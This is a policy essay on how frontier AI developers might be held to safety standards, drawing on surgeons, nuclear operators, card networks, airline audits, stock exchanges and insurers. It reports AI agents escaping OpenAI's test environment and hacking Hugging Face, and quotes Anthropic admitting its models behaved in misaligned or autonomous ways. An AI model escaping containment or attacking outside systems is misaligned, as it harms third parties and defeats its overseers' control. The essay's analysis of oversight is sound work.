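Members of a profession have to agree on a set of practices before they can tell a good employer from a bad one. The surgeons had a one-page list that a visitor could check in a day. Nuclear operators ran similar machines, and many of their managers had trained in the Navy's reactor programme. Without such agreement, staff at a criticised company can reasonably reply that the critics just prefer a different method.

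The members also need something they can withhold from an institution and take elsewhere. A surgeon could move to an approved hospital, and a medical student could choose a better school, but a threat to leave is weak if every employer has the same fault.

Pressure between companies, like INPO's, depends on their suffering for one another's failures. Suppose *n* companies could share the cost of supervising a careless rival. Each of them gains from doing so when

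d·(h − g) ≥ k/n

Here *k* is the yearly cost of supervision, *d* is how much supervision reduces the yearly chance of an accident at the rival, *h* is the harm an accident would do to each of the others, and *g* is the business each would gain from the accident.

Suppose 50 operators would each lose $400m if a particular weak plant had an accident. Supervision costs $10m a year and lowers the annual chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. That is worth $0.8m a year to each operator, so none would pay the $10m alone, but each should be willing to pay a fiftieth of it, or $0.2m. In the 1980s most American utilities were local monopolies, so an operator in Ohio won no customers when a reactor in Pennsylvania closed, and *g* was close to zero.

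Competition changes the result. If five companies share the same cost and each would pick up $300m of the failed rival's business, supervision is worth only $0.2m to each company but costs it $2m, so they would do better to let the rival fail. The harm to each company would have to exceed $1.3bn before supervision was worth paying for. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why INPO would be hard to copy in an industry of a few fierce competitors, unless an accident would badly damage all of them.

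### AI developers as hostages of one another

There is good evidence that AI developers suffer for one another's failures. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the next three months, the incident contributed to a resignation at Anthropic, calls for new laws and a meeting of chief executives at the White House.

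An earlier case had the opposite result. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which forced the company to disable them worldwide for about two weeks. According to TechCentral, the heads of its rivals Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI then publicly welcomed a plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded standards body. They seem to have concluded that the government could do the same to them.

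But AI developers also gain from one another's troubles, as OpenAI did when it took over work that the Pentagon had withdrawn from Anthropic. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee because competitors were "blazing ahead", and says OpenAI cut its testing time for the same reason. He wants Congress to require developers to join an industry body, so that none loses ground to its rivals by investing in safety. He estimates that the body might have only a dozen members, each with a great deal of influence. To counter that, he proposes independent board members, strong protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to intervene.

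AI chief executives have put some pressure on each other without a law. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day. This resembles INPO's meetings, where no executive wanted to look careless in front of the others. The oil spill commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* likewise recommends that chief executives collectively press their peers to perform better. But matching a rival's promise is much easier than carrying it out, and nobody in the AI industry has INPO's power to visit every member and report back to the rest.

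Hassabis expects prestige to help persuade developers to have their models tested. He told Axios that testing would show that a developer mattered, and called this "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". It may well persuade a company that wants investors to count it among the leaders. But a developer would gain this prestige by being important enough to test, however its model performed, whereas the surgeons' list conferred prestige only on hospitals that passed.

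### Staff who can sign, resign or refuse

AI researchers are scarce and well paid, and their employers compete for them, so they ought to have some of the surgeons' power. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to create the technical and political means to control how quickly companies automate AI research. One version of the published list had 1,171 names. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier developers' staff (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary on AI policy). Her guess implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

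So many signatures show that concern about the pace of development is common inside the companies. But the statement was a request to the government, and its signatories did not promise to refuse any work or avoid any employer. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that they disagreed about what they were asking for. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that they broadly agreed. Employees take little risk when they sign a statement that their boss has also signed, and their employer loses nothing by agreeing with it.

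Resigning is a greater sacrifice and has occasionally had a large effect. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, just after reading an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how Amodei and Altman endorsed slower development after he resigned. His resignation also drew lawmakers' attention.

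Coxon's influence came from publicity, though, and Anthropic could continue its work without him. A surgeon who left took patients along, whereas a researcher who leaves takes expertise, which may be valuable, but not the models, computers or customers. There is also no accredited developer to move to, so a researcher who objects to one company's safety practices can join a competitor with similar practices or leave the field. The people most worried about safety may be the ones who leave.

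Collective refusal would be more serious. If the few dozen people who know how to run a large training project refused to work for unaccredited developers, a company might have to comply within weeks. But software engineers have no equivalent of a medical licence, and no professional body can discipline them for working for an unaccredited employer.

### A practice worth agreeing on

The researchers do have a candidate for a shared standard. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it to see what a model was trying to do, and OpenAI's staff used these records to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta argued in a joint paper that developers should preserve people's ability to do this. The request resembles the surgeons' demand for accurate medical records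 because both concern a practice that makes later inspection possible, and neither requires anyone to agree on results.

In the summer of 2026, some AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs, and Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. OpenAI has since said it agrees that keeping models' reasoning readable requires a commitment from the whole industry.

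Each developer will hesitate to make that commitment alone, because a less readable model might be more capable. Hospitals did not face this trade-off, since keeping good records did not make their surgeons worse. The AI field also lacks standards for evaluators. When Anthropic announced that it would bring them in, it admitted that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it, according to CNBC (2026).

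### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, had done that investigation with help from Redwood.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information. In September the news site The Information had published details of how the company's latest model worked, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, a private messaging app. Some of those messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Financial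 Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that they do not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company also told NPR, the American public radio network, that all three had violated its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

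The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and believe the company wanted to punish them for their views or their contact with evaluators. They say they never received a written explanation. Korbak posted that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. OpenAI told Wang it had dismissed her over her access to an executive's email, access that she says she had asked the company to remove almost a year earlier. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals.

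It isn't possible to tell from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has given no details of what information was mishandled, which makes its case hard to check, though employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. The researchers have been much more specific, but they can't know everything the investigators found.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on the answer. Korbak and Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside evaluators. This is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on staff to tell assessors what is going on. Such fear can lead to disaster, as other industries have seen. Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, 46 percent of crew members surveyed on the rig thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

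If OpenAI's account is accurate, another difficulty is that evaluators may need to understand a model's design, which is a valuable trade secret. Nuclear operators could open their plants to each other's staff because they had few commercial secrets to keep from one another. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, which would protect both the secrets and the employees who handle them.

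They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked these to its commitments under the White House agreement of September. California sued the company the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Political pressure is at least as likely to explain the agreements as staff opinion is.

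The evaluators still lack the "employee-like" access that Altman promised. Apollo sent six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Its head of research complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

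Apollo won the right to explain these limits in public and has already used it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right essential. But Apollo went ahead with a pilot that it considered too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. The surgeons could leave a substandard hospital off their list, whereas an evaluator that turns down a developer's terms learns nothing, and the developer can invite someone else.

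### Doubts about the evaluators

A profession's judgement has little force if powerful outsiders think it is biased. Trump administration officials have been wary of AI evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that these ties nearly ruled out third-party evaluation. The president still endorsed outside auditors in September, in an accord with no legal force.

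The suspicion is partly fair. The evaluators and the developers' safety staff belong to a small community whose members often know each other, publish together and move between the same organisations. Shared training and beliefs are normal in a profession, and DiMaggio and Powell thought professional norms spread through them. But few people objected to what the surgeons believed about medical records, while the government and some developers strongly object to slowing AI down. A critic can therefore dismiss an unfavourable assessment as an argument for a slowdown.

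Evaluators can partly answer this by reporting facts that people can check, whatever their views on AI's future. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack established how many agents took part and what they did, and those findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted faster development. An accreditor would have to decide whether a developer as a whole is safe enough, which requires much more judgement.

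## Market access: card networks, airlines, stock exchanges and business customers

Professional pressure works only on a company that needs the profession's goodwill. A company that controls access to a market can enforce a standard more simply, by writing it into its contracts and refusing to deal with anyone who won't accept it, as the payment card networks did with shops.

### How the card networks bind shops

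Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004. Each network had been running its own security programme, so a shop that took several kinds of card faced several sets of rules. The common standard has twelve main requirements, covering matters such as firewalls, encryption, staff access to card data and regular testing. In 2006 the networks set up a council to maintain the standard and decide which assessors are qualified. The council has no power to punish a shop, but the networks can do so through a chain of contracts:

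1. A network admits banks that handle card payments for shops. Its rules make each bank answerable for the security of the shops it serves.
2. The bank puts the same duty into its contract with each shop, along with a right to recover any charges the network imposes.
3. The shop shows every year that it complies. Under Visa's rules, a shop with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a report from a qualified assessor or its own trained auditor. Most smaller shops fill in a questionnaire about themselves.
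4. If thieves steal card data, the network can insist on a forensic investigation. It can then charge the bank for fraud and replacement cards, and the bank passes the bill to the shop.
5. In the worst case the bank stops handling the shop's payments. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped, where an entry normally stays for five years, and other banks check it before taking on a new customer.

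An online retailer has few ways to get paid other than by card, so *s* in the earlier formula is close to 1. Mastercard's list keeps *a* close to zero.

After thieves stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco's systems in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks about $13m, and the banks took the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties. By then a few American states, including Nevada, had written the card standard into law, but only after the networks had made it a condition of business across the country.

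The contracts had little effect until the networks enforced them. In early 2006 only about 12 percent of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied. That December, Visa said it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline the following year, and set aside $20m to reward banks whose merchants met it. By the end of 2007 about 77 percent had complied. Fines of this size are trivial to a large retailer, so they probably worked by giving banks a reason to press their merchants to comply.

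Passing the yearly assessment is easier than staying compliant. Verizon, which sells card security assessments, reported that 55.4 percent of organisations met every requirement when its assessors checked them between annual assessments in 2016, compared with 27.9 percent in 2019 and 43.4 percent in 2020. An organisation fails this test if it misses even one of hundreds of detailed controls, and Verizon's clients aren't a random sample. Still, many companies seem to hold a valid certificate while falling short of the standard, a gap that sociologists call decoupling.

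### The Target breach

In September 2013 an assessor found that the American retailer Target met the standard. Two months later, attackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into Target's network and put malicious software on its tills. They took about 40 million card numbers in under three weeks. Senate committee staff later concluded that Target had apparently failed to respond to several automated warnings from its security software.

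The networks' standard answer to cases like this was that, as a Visa executive said in 2009, no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This defence is hard to refute but not very informative. An investigator who examines a company after a breach will usually find some requirement it had missed, and Verizon's figures imply that the same would be true of many companies that had not been breached.

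Target agreed to pay up to $67m to banks that had issued Visa cards and another $39m to settle claims by other banks. It put the total cost of the breach at $292m before insurance. But it never lost the ability to accept cards. Target was selling more than $70bn of goods a year, and a network that cut it off would have lost its fees on those sales and annoyed millions of cardholders.

CardSystems Solutions fared worse than Target. It processed payments for small merchants, and a breach in 2005 exposed up to 40 million card accounts. Like Target, it had passed an assessment the year before. Visa and American Express announced they would no longer let it handle their cards, and the company was sold within months. Its merchants could move to another processor, so the networks lost little by expelling it. Shoppers could not replace Target so easily, and it had to pay but was not expelled. A frontier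 AI developer is likely to be treated more like Target.

### Airlines and their safety audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, introduced the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Auditors examine how an airline manages safety in its flying, maintenance, cabin, ground handling, cargo and security operations. IATA has required all its members to be on the IOSA register since 2009, and airlines must renew their registration every two years.

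An airline can do well without joining IATA, as Ryanair has. Partner airlines put more pressure on a carrier to pass IOSA, IATA's safety audit. An airline that sells seats on another's flights under its own name shares the blame for an accident. The American government also expects American airlines to check the safety of foreign partners, and accepts an IOSA audit as one way to do this. A carrier that wants passengers from a large American airline therefore has good reason to register, whereas a small domestic carrier with no partners can ignore the audit.

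Registered airlines had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, against 1.70 for other airlines, according to IATA. This doesn't show that the audit prevents accidents, because airlines that register tend to be larger, to fly newer aircraft and to come from countries with capable regulators, all of which would make them safer anyway. The comparison also rests on only about 46 accidents worldwide, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. A better test would follow the same airlines before and after they registered and compare them with airlines that had not.

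An airline that only wants to avoid dangerous partners may not care whether an audit makes airlines safer or just identifies the safe ones, since either would help it choose. The distinction matters much more to someone who wants to make the audit compulsory for all airlines. If the audit mainly identifies airlines that are already safe, forcing unsafe ones to go through it won't do much for their passengers.

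### The New York Stock Exchange's audit rule

In January 1933 the New York Stock Exchange announced that, from July 1, companies applying to list their shares would need to have independent accountants audit their financial statements. Companies also had to agree to annual audits afterwards.

The exchange had little doubt that companies could comply. According to the economist George Benston, independent accountants already audited 82 percent of its listed companies in 1926. The rule made this common practice a condition of listing when the exchange needed to look respectable. Share prices had collapsed, the Senate was investigating Wall Street, and many Americans had lost money in the Swedish financier Ivar Kreuger's companies, whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent.

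Before the exchange's rule took effect, President Roosevelt signed the Securities Act in May 1933, which required audited accounts for new public offerings. A second law in 1934 extended the requirement to companies already listed. Nobody can tell how strictly the exchange would have enforced its rule alone, or whether companies would have moved to a rival exchange to escape it. The episode shows that an exchange can require something most of its companies already do, but it is weaker evidence that one would require an unfamiliar and expensive assessment.

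### When thousands of customers ask

Most business standards spread without a central gatekeeper such as Visa or a stock exchange. ISO 9001, which covers quality management, became a common requirement because many separate manufacturers and public buyers asked their suppliers for it. Software companies get similar requests for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, and for SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A type 1 report covers the design of those controls at one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

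Business customers acting separately can make it hard for a supplier to do without a certificate, but each customer can make an exception. A buyer who badly wants a product can accept a type 1 report or a completed questionnaire instead. Nobody can expel a careless supplier from the whole market, and a supplier that loses one customer over a bad report can approach another.

The certificate can still be good for business. In a 2006 paper, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King examined eleven years of data on American factories and found that factories grew faster after they obtained ISO 9000 certification. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers for themselves. Terlaak and King concluded that the certificate works as a signal. Buyers seem to have rewarded factories for showing a quality they already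 had, much as the airline audit may single out airlines that were already safe. Strong demand for a certificate is therefore poor evidence that it improves conduct.

Buyers of AI have not yet agreed on what to ask for. Faveri and colleagues found that companies were unsure which AI standards to meet and whom to hire to check their compliance. They cite a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. A developer that faces many different requests can often choose the easiest to satisfy.

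### What an AI management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that has come closest to being commonly requested. It is a management standard, which means it specifies how a company should organise its work. Mueller and Yoo distinguish this type from technical standards, such as testing procedures. Besides the duties on risk and responsibility described earlier, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider how its systems affect people and to audit itself. The company decides which of the 38 controls listed in an annex apply, and has to justify leaving any out. It also decides which products and activities the certificate will cover.

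OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud business hold the certificate. So do Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for some of their AI services.

None of these certificates shows that a model is safe. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may, for example, help someone plan a cyberattack. A cautious developer and a reckless one could both pass if each had a documented method for assessing risk and followed it. Certificates of this kind also normally last three years, with yearly checks, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

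Anthropic has held its certificate since January 2025. In the first risk factor of its share offering prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company admits that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". This is consistent with holding the certificate, because a company can have an orderly process for managing risks that it has not eliminated. Buyers who want evidence about behaviour would need something else, such as AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents linked to insurance.

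### Who could refuse a frontier developer

Customers might eventually settle on a more demanding certificate, but a single gatekeeper could act much faster. Several companies have something that a frontier developer needs:

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could withhold | What it would lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms | Computing capacity and a sales channel | Very large contracts, and value in any shares it owns |
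| Chip suppliers | Advanced chips | Orders that a rival might take |
| Large business customers | Revenue | A model that its own products may depend on |
| Stock exchanges | A listing | Fees and prestige, to another exchange |
| Underwriters | Help in selling shares | Fees, to another bank |
| Investors | New money | A share of future profits |

The cloud platforms look most like the card networks, because a developer can't train or sell a large model without computing capacity. By September 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic warns in its revised prospectus, summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that without enough capacity it may be unable to train competitive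 models or serve its customers properly.

But the platforms depend on the developers too. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon over ten years. It will also pay SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, about $3.1bn a month once all the promised capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. No single shop matters this much to Visa. A platform that refused to serve a developer would lose less than these sums suggest, because computing capacity is scarce and the platform could probably sell much of it to someone else. This scarcity makes a refusal easier to afford, but it doesn't give the platform a reason to refuse.

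Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, as does Google. Each stake was worth more than $100bn at the share offering price. Amazon's stake is therefore worth at least nine times Amazon's average annual income from the computing contract, and a dispute that lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon over $10bn even if it lost no sales.

As owners of stakes in Anthropic, Amazon and Google have a reason to investigate its safety, because a serious accident could destroy much of their investment. They would want to know about a problem early, but they could ask for that information privately. They would also have a motive to keep quiet about what they learned, since they would gain nothing from a public finding that their own investment was unsafe.

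According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust meant to represent Anthropic's public mission elects most of the board. With so little voting power, Amazon or Google would have to press for accreditation through their supply contracts, and they would probably have to wait until Anthropic wanted new terms.

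A platform that builds rival models, as Google does with Gemini and SpaceX does with Grok, has a different motive because it might be glad to slow Anthropic down. Anthropic could then reasonably call the demand an excuse, unless the platform underwent the same assessment.

There are fewer chip suppliers than cloud platforms, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips. But TSMC sells mainly to chip designers, so it would have to pass a safety requirement on to AI developers through them. Nvidia deals with the AI industry more directly. Mueller and Yoo write that its CUDA software was at one point almost indispensable for training advanced models, but that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has found ways around parts of it. Nvidia's rivals, including AMD and the cloud companies that design their own chips, are eager to take its orders. Nvidia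 also relies on OpenAI as a major customer, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC joined Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in buying $26bn of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. So the suppliers best placed to demand accreditation put more money into a leading developer, and no report suggests any of them made accreditation a condition.

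Large customers have more influence over Anthropic than its size might suggest. Two business clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A fifth of third-quarter revenue would be about $3.4bn. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m that quarter, so losing both clients would hurt it badly, even after it saved or resold the computing power they used.

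If the belief is right, though, neither client is a typical buyer. SpaceX sells Anthropic computing capacity and competes with it. Microsoft warned during the Pentagon dispute that Anthropic's software could be hard to replace. Customers like these can negotiate their own assurances and have little need for a certificate that every other buyer could read. A large bank would have more reason to ask for one, but it would probably make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's sales.

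### The exchange and the underwriters

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3bn, the largest public offering on record. With the suppliers' $26bn, the total was $107.3bn.

Nasdaq could have followed the New York Stock Exchange's example from 1933 and made an independent assessment of safety a condition of listing, but the New York exchange would have been willing to list the company instead. Stock exchanges are also less free to make such rules than they were in 1933, because the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now has to approve most of their rule changes. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's board diversity rules, holding that the SEC should not have approved them because they had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. A rule on AI safety would be easier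 to defend, because Anthropic itself tells investors that dangerous behaviour by its models could damage its business.

A stock exchange is best placed to require accreditation before a company's shares start trading, because delisting the company later harms shareholders, many of whom had no say in its conduct. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that up to a fifth of the offering was set aside for individual investors. Nasdaq would now find it as hard to delist Anthropic as the Joint Commission finds it to withdraw accreditation from a town's only hospital.

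Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares, have a stronger legal reason to ask questions. Under the Securities Act, investors can sue them over a misleading prospectus, and their main defence is that they investigated the company with reasonable care. They therefore routinely ask accountants for comfort letters about financial figures, and could ask for an outside assessor's report on safety claims in the same way. But this liability is for false or missing statements to investors, so a bank can usually protect itself by making sure the prospectus fully describes a danger, even if the developer does nothing to reduce it.

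### What the share offerings disclose

Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. One is that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

The filing is less useful for checking how well Anthropic handles those dangers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by an AI commentator, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company intends to go ahead with evaluators working inside it, and that it will not slow its development alone and wants the rest of the industry to move with it. Amodei sounded firmer on the day trading began, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe (*Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Hindustan Times). Investors have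 to take that promise largely on trust, because securities law required an independent audit of Anthropic's finances but does not require one of its safety practices.

Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing says little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus written for the public. A second prospectus would cover more risks, but the company would still be describing itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure can't settle whether a developer is safe, because many relevant details are properly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They want auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that investors can use. They recommend that the leading developers aim soon for the second of four levels of assurance, at which auditors rely less on the company's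 statements and examine its risks as a whole.

Investors showed little sign of insisting on this kind of accreditation. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell more shares than planned, at a price above its original range. Anthropic also had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments before the sale, so it could easily have done without a fund that required accreditation.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. By December it was struggling to raise $20bn, having lowered its target from $30bn, and was using up billions of dollars a month, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). It has also signed up for around $750bn of computing by the end of the decade. Because it needs so much money, a large investor could ask a lot of it. But the reported worries are about its losses and slowing sales, and an investor who shares them might prefer that OpenAI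 spend less time on assessments and release products sooner.

OpenAI has postponed its listing until the first half of 2027. It filed confidentially in June, according to the Taiwanese news report *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年* (聯合新聞網), so the public can't yet see what it will tell investors about outside assessment. An exchange or a group of underwriters could still ask for an independent report before the shares go on sale. OpenAI could reply that nobody required Anthropic to provide one, and it could turn to other banks or another exchange.

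## Insurance: cover and premiums as a reason to be certified

An insurer has a more direct reason than a bank or a stock exchange to find out whether a company is safe, because it pays for accidents. Since the nineteenth century, insurers have made customers accept inspections and meet standards that no law required.

### How an insurer gives a standard force

An insurer can put pressure on a customer in several steps, though it doesn't always take all of them:

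1. It sorts applicants into classes that are likely to cost it different amounts, such as owners of brick and wooden warehouses.
2. It sets a premium for each class, so that meeting a standard saves money.
3. It inspects the applicant, or reads a certifier's report, to check that it has chosen the right class.
4. It excludes losses that it can't estimate or doesn't want to pay for.
5. It refuses to insure anyone who lacks a certificate. If the certificate lapses or the customer lied about it, the insurer may also dispute a claim. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, already work this way in insurance against cyberattacks.

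Suppose a warehouse fire would cost the insurer $20m, and approved sprinklers cut the yearly chance of a fire from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. Expected claims fall from $100,000 a year to $40,000, so the insurer can offer a discount of up to $60,000. An owner who can install and run sprinklers for $40,000 a year will do so. This discount is part of P in the earlier formula.

A discount alone has no compulsory force, because the owner can pay the full premium or go without insurance. A refusal to insure matters much more when someone else requires insurance, as mortgage lenders do for buildings. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil in 2012 by cutting off their liability insurance. Nearly all major oil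 terminals require that insurance, so an uninsured tanker had almost nowhere to unload.

### Steam boilers, from Hartford to the TÜV

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year a group of engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance as one product. An inspector examined each boiler, told the owner what to repair, and returned periodically during the policy. The company spent a large share of its premiums on inspectors, which was sensible because finding a thin plate or a jammed safety valve cost much less than paying for an explosion.

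After an explosion at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, about twenty boiler owners organised their own inspections by founding a society for the "supervision and insurance" of steam boilers. Owners elsewhere in Germany soon formed similar associations. In the early 1870s Prussia began to excuse members' boilers from state inspections, much as Medicare later excused accredited hospitals. The associations grew into today's TÜV organisations (short for "technical inspection association"), which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plant. Government recognition probably contributed more to that growth than insurance did.

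Insurers never inspected every boiler, since an American owner who disliked inspectors could go uninsured, and serious explosions continued. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, two years after a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code that states and cities later adopted. By then insurers' inspectors had half a century of experience that the code's drafters could draw on, so the inspectors' work probably also protected people near uninsured boilers.

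### Underwriters Laboratories

Electricity was another new danger for fire insurers. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect wiring for insurers around the time of the 1893 World's Fair. In 1894, with fire insurers' backing, he opened a small testing laboratory called the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The laboratory tested electrical products against its own standards and told insurers which ones had passed.

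Trout and colleagues describe how UL's mark became an informal test of whether an insurer would accept a product, although no general law required it. Retailers and wholesale buyers began to look for the mark too. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had also founded, drafted model codes that require certain products to be certified by approved laboratories. Once states and cities adopted those codes, builders had to use certified products regardless of their insurer's view.

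A UL standard can lead to a requirement in the national electrical code within a few years. In 1995 UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects a dangerous electrical arc. It published a standard for the device in late 1996, and the code required the device in 1999. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device can explain only part of that fall, since the requirement applied mainly to new wiring and other equipment also improved.

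Manufacturers, rather than insurers, now pay for UL's tests. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who lost money if it made a mistake. He thinks testing paid for by manufacturers still works because the person who buys an appliance is usually the person it might hurt, so buyers want honest tests.

### Whether insurers make good regulators

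The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can prevent the carelessness people often expect when someone else will pay for the damage, and may do a regulator's work better than the government. Insurers collect detailed information about losses, can charge each customer according to its conduct, and lose money if they judge badly. Ben-Shahar and Logue suggested that insurance could replace some government regulation in areas such as food safety and company accounts.

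Anaesthesia is one of the best cases for the view that insurers can improve safety. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers let the American Society of Anesthesiologists study their confidential claims files to find out what was going wrong. The society used the results to develop better practices, and doctors who adopted them got premium reductions of 15 to 25 percent. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also spread during those years, so the insurers' role can't explain the whole decline.

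Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who study insurance law, replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such successes are unusual. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, who can copy the results. A customer that becomes safer may move to another insurer when its one-year policy ends. Inspection is expensive, and an insurer can often protect itself more cheaply by raising the premium, limiting what it will pay, or excluding the risk. To make a profit, it has to predict losses well enough, but it doesn't always have to prevent them.

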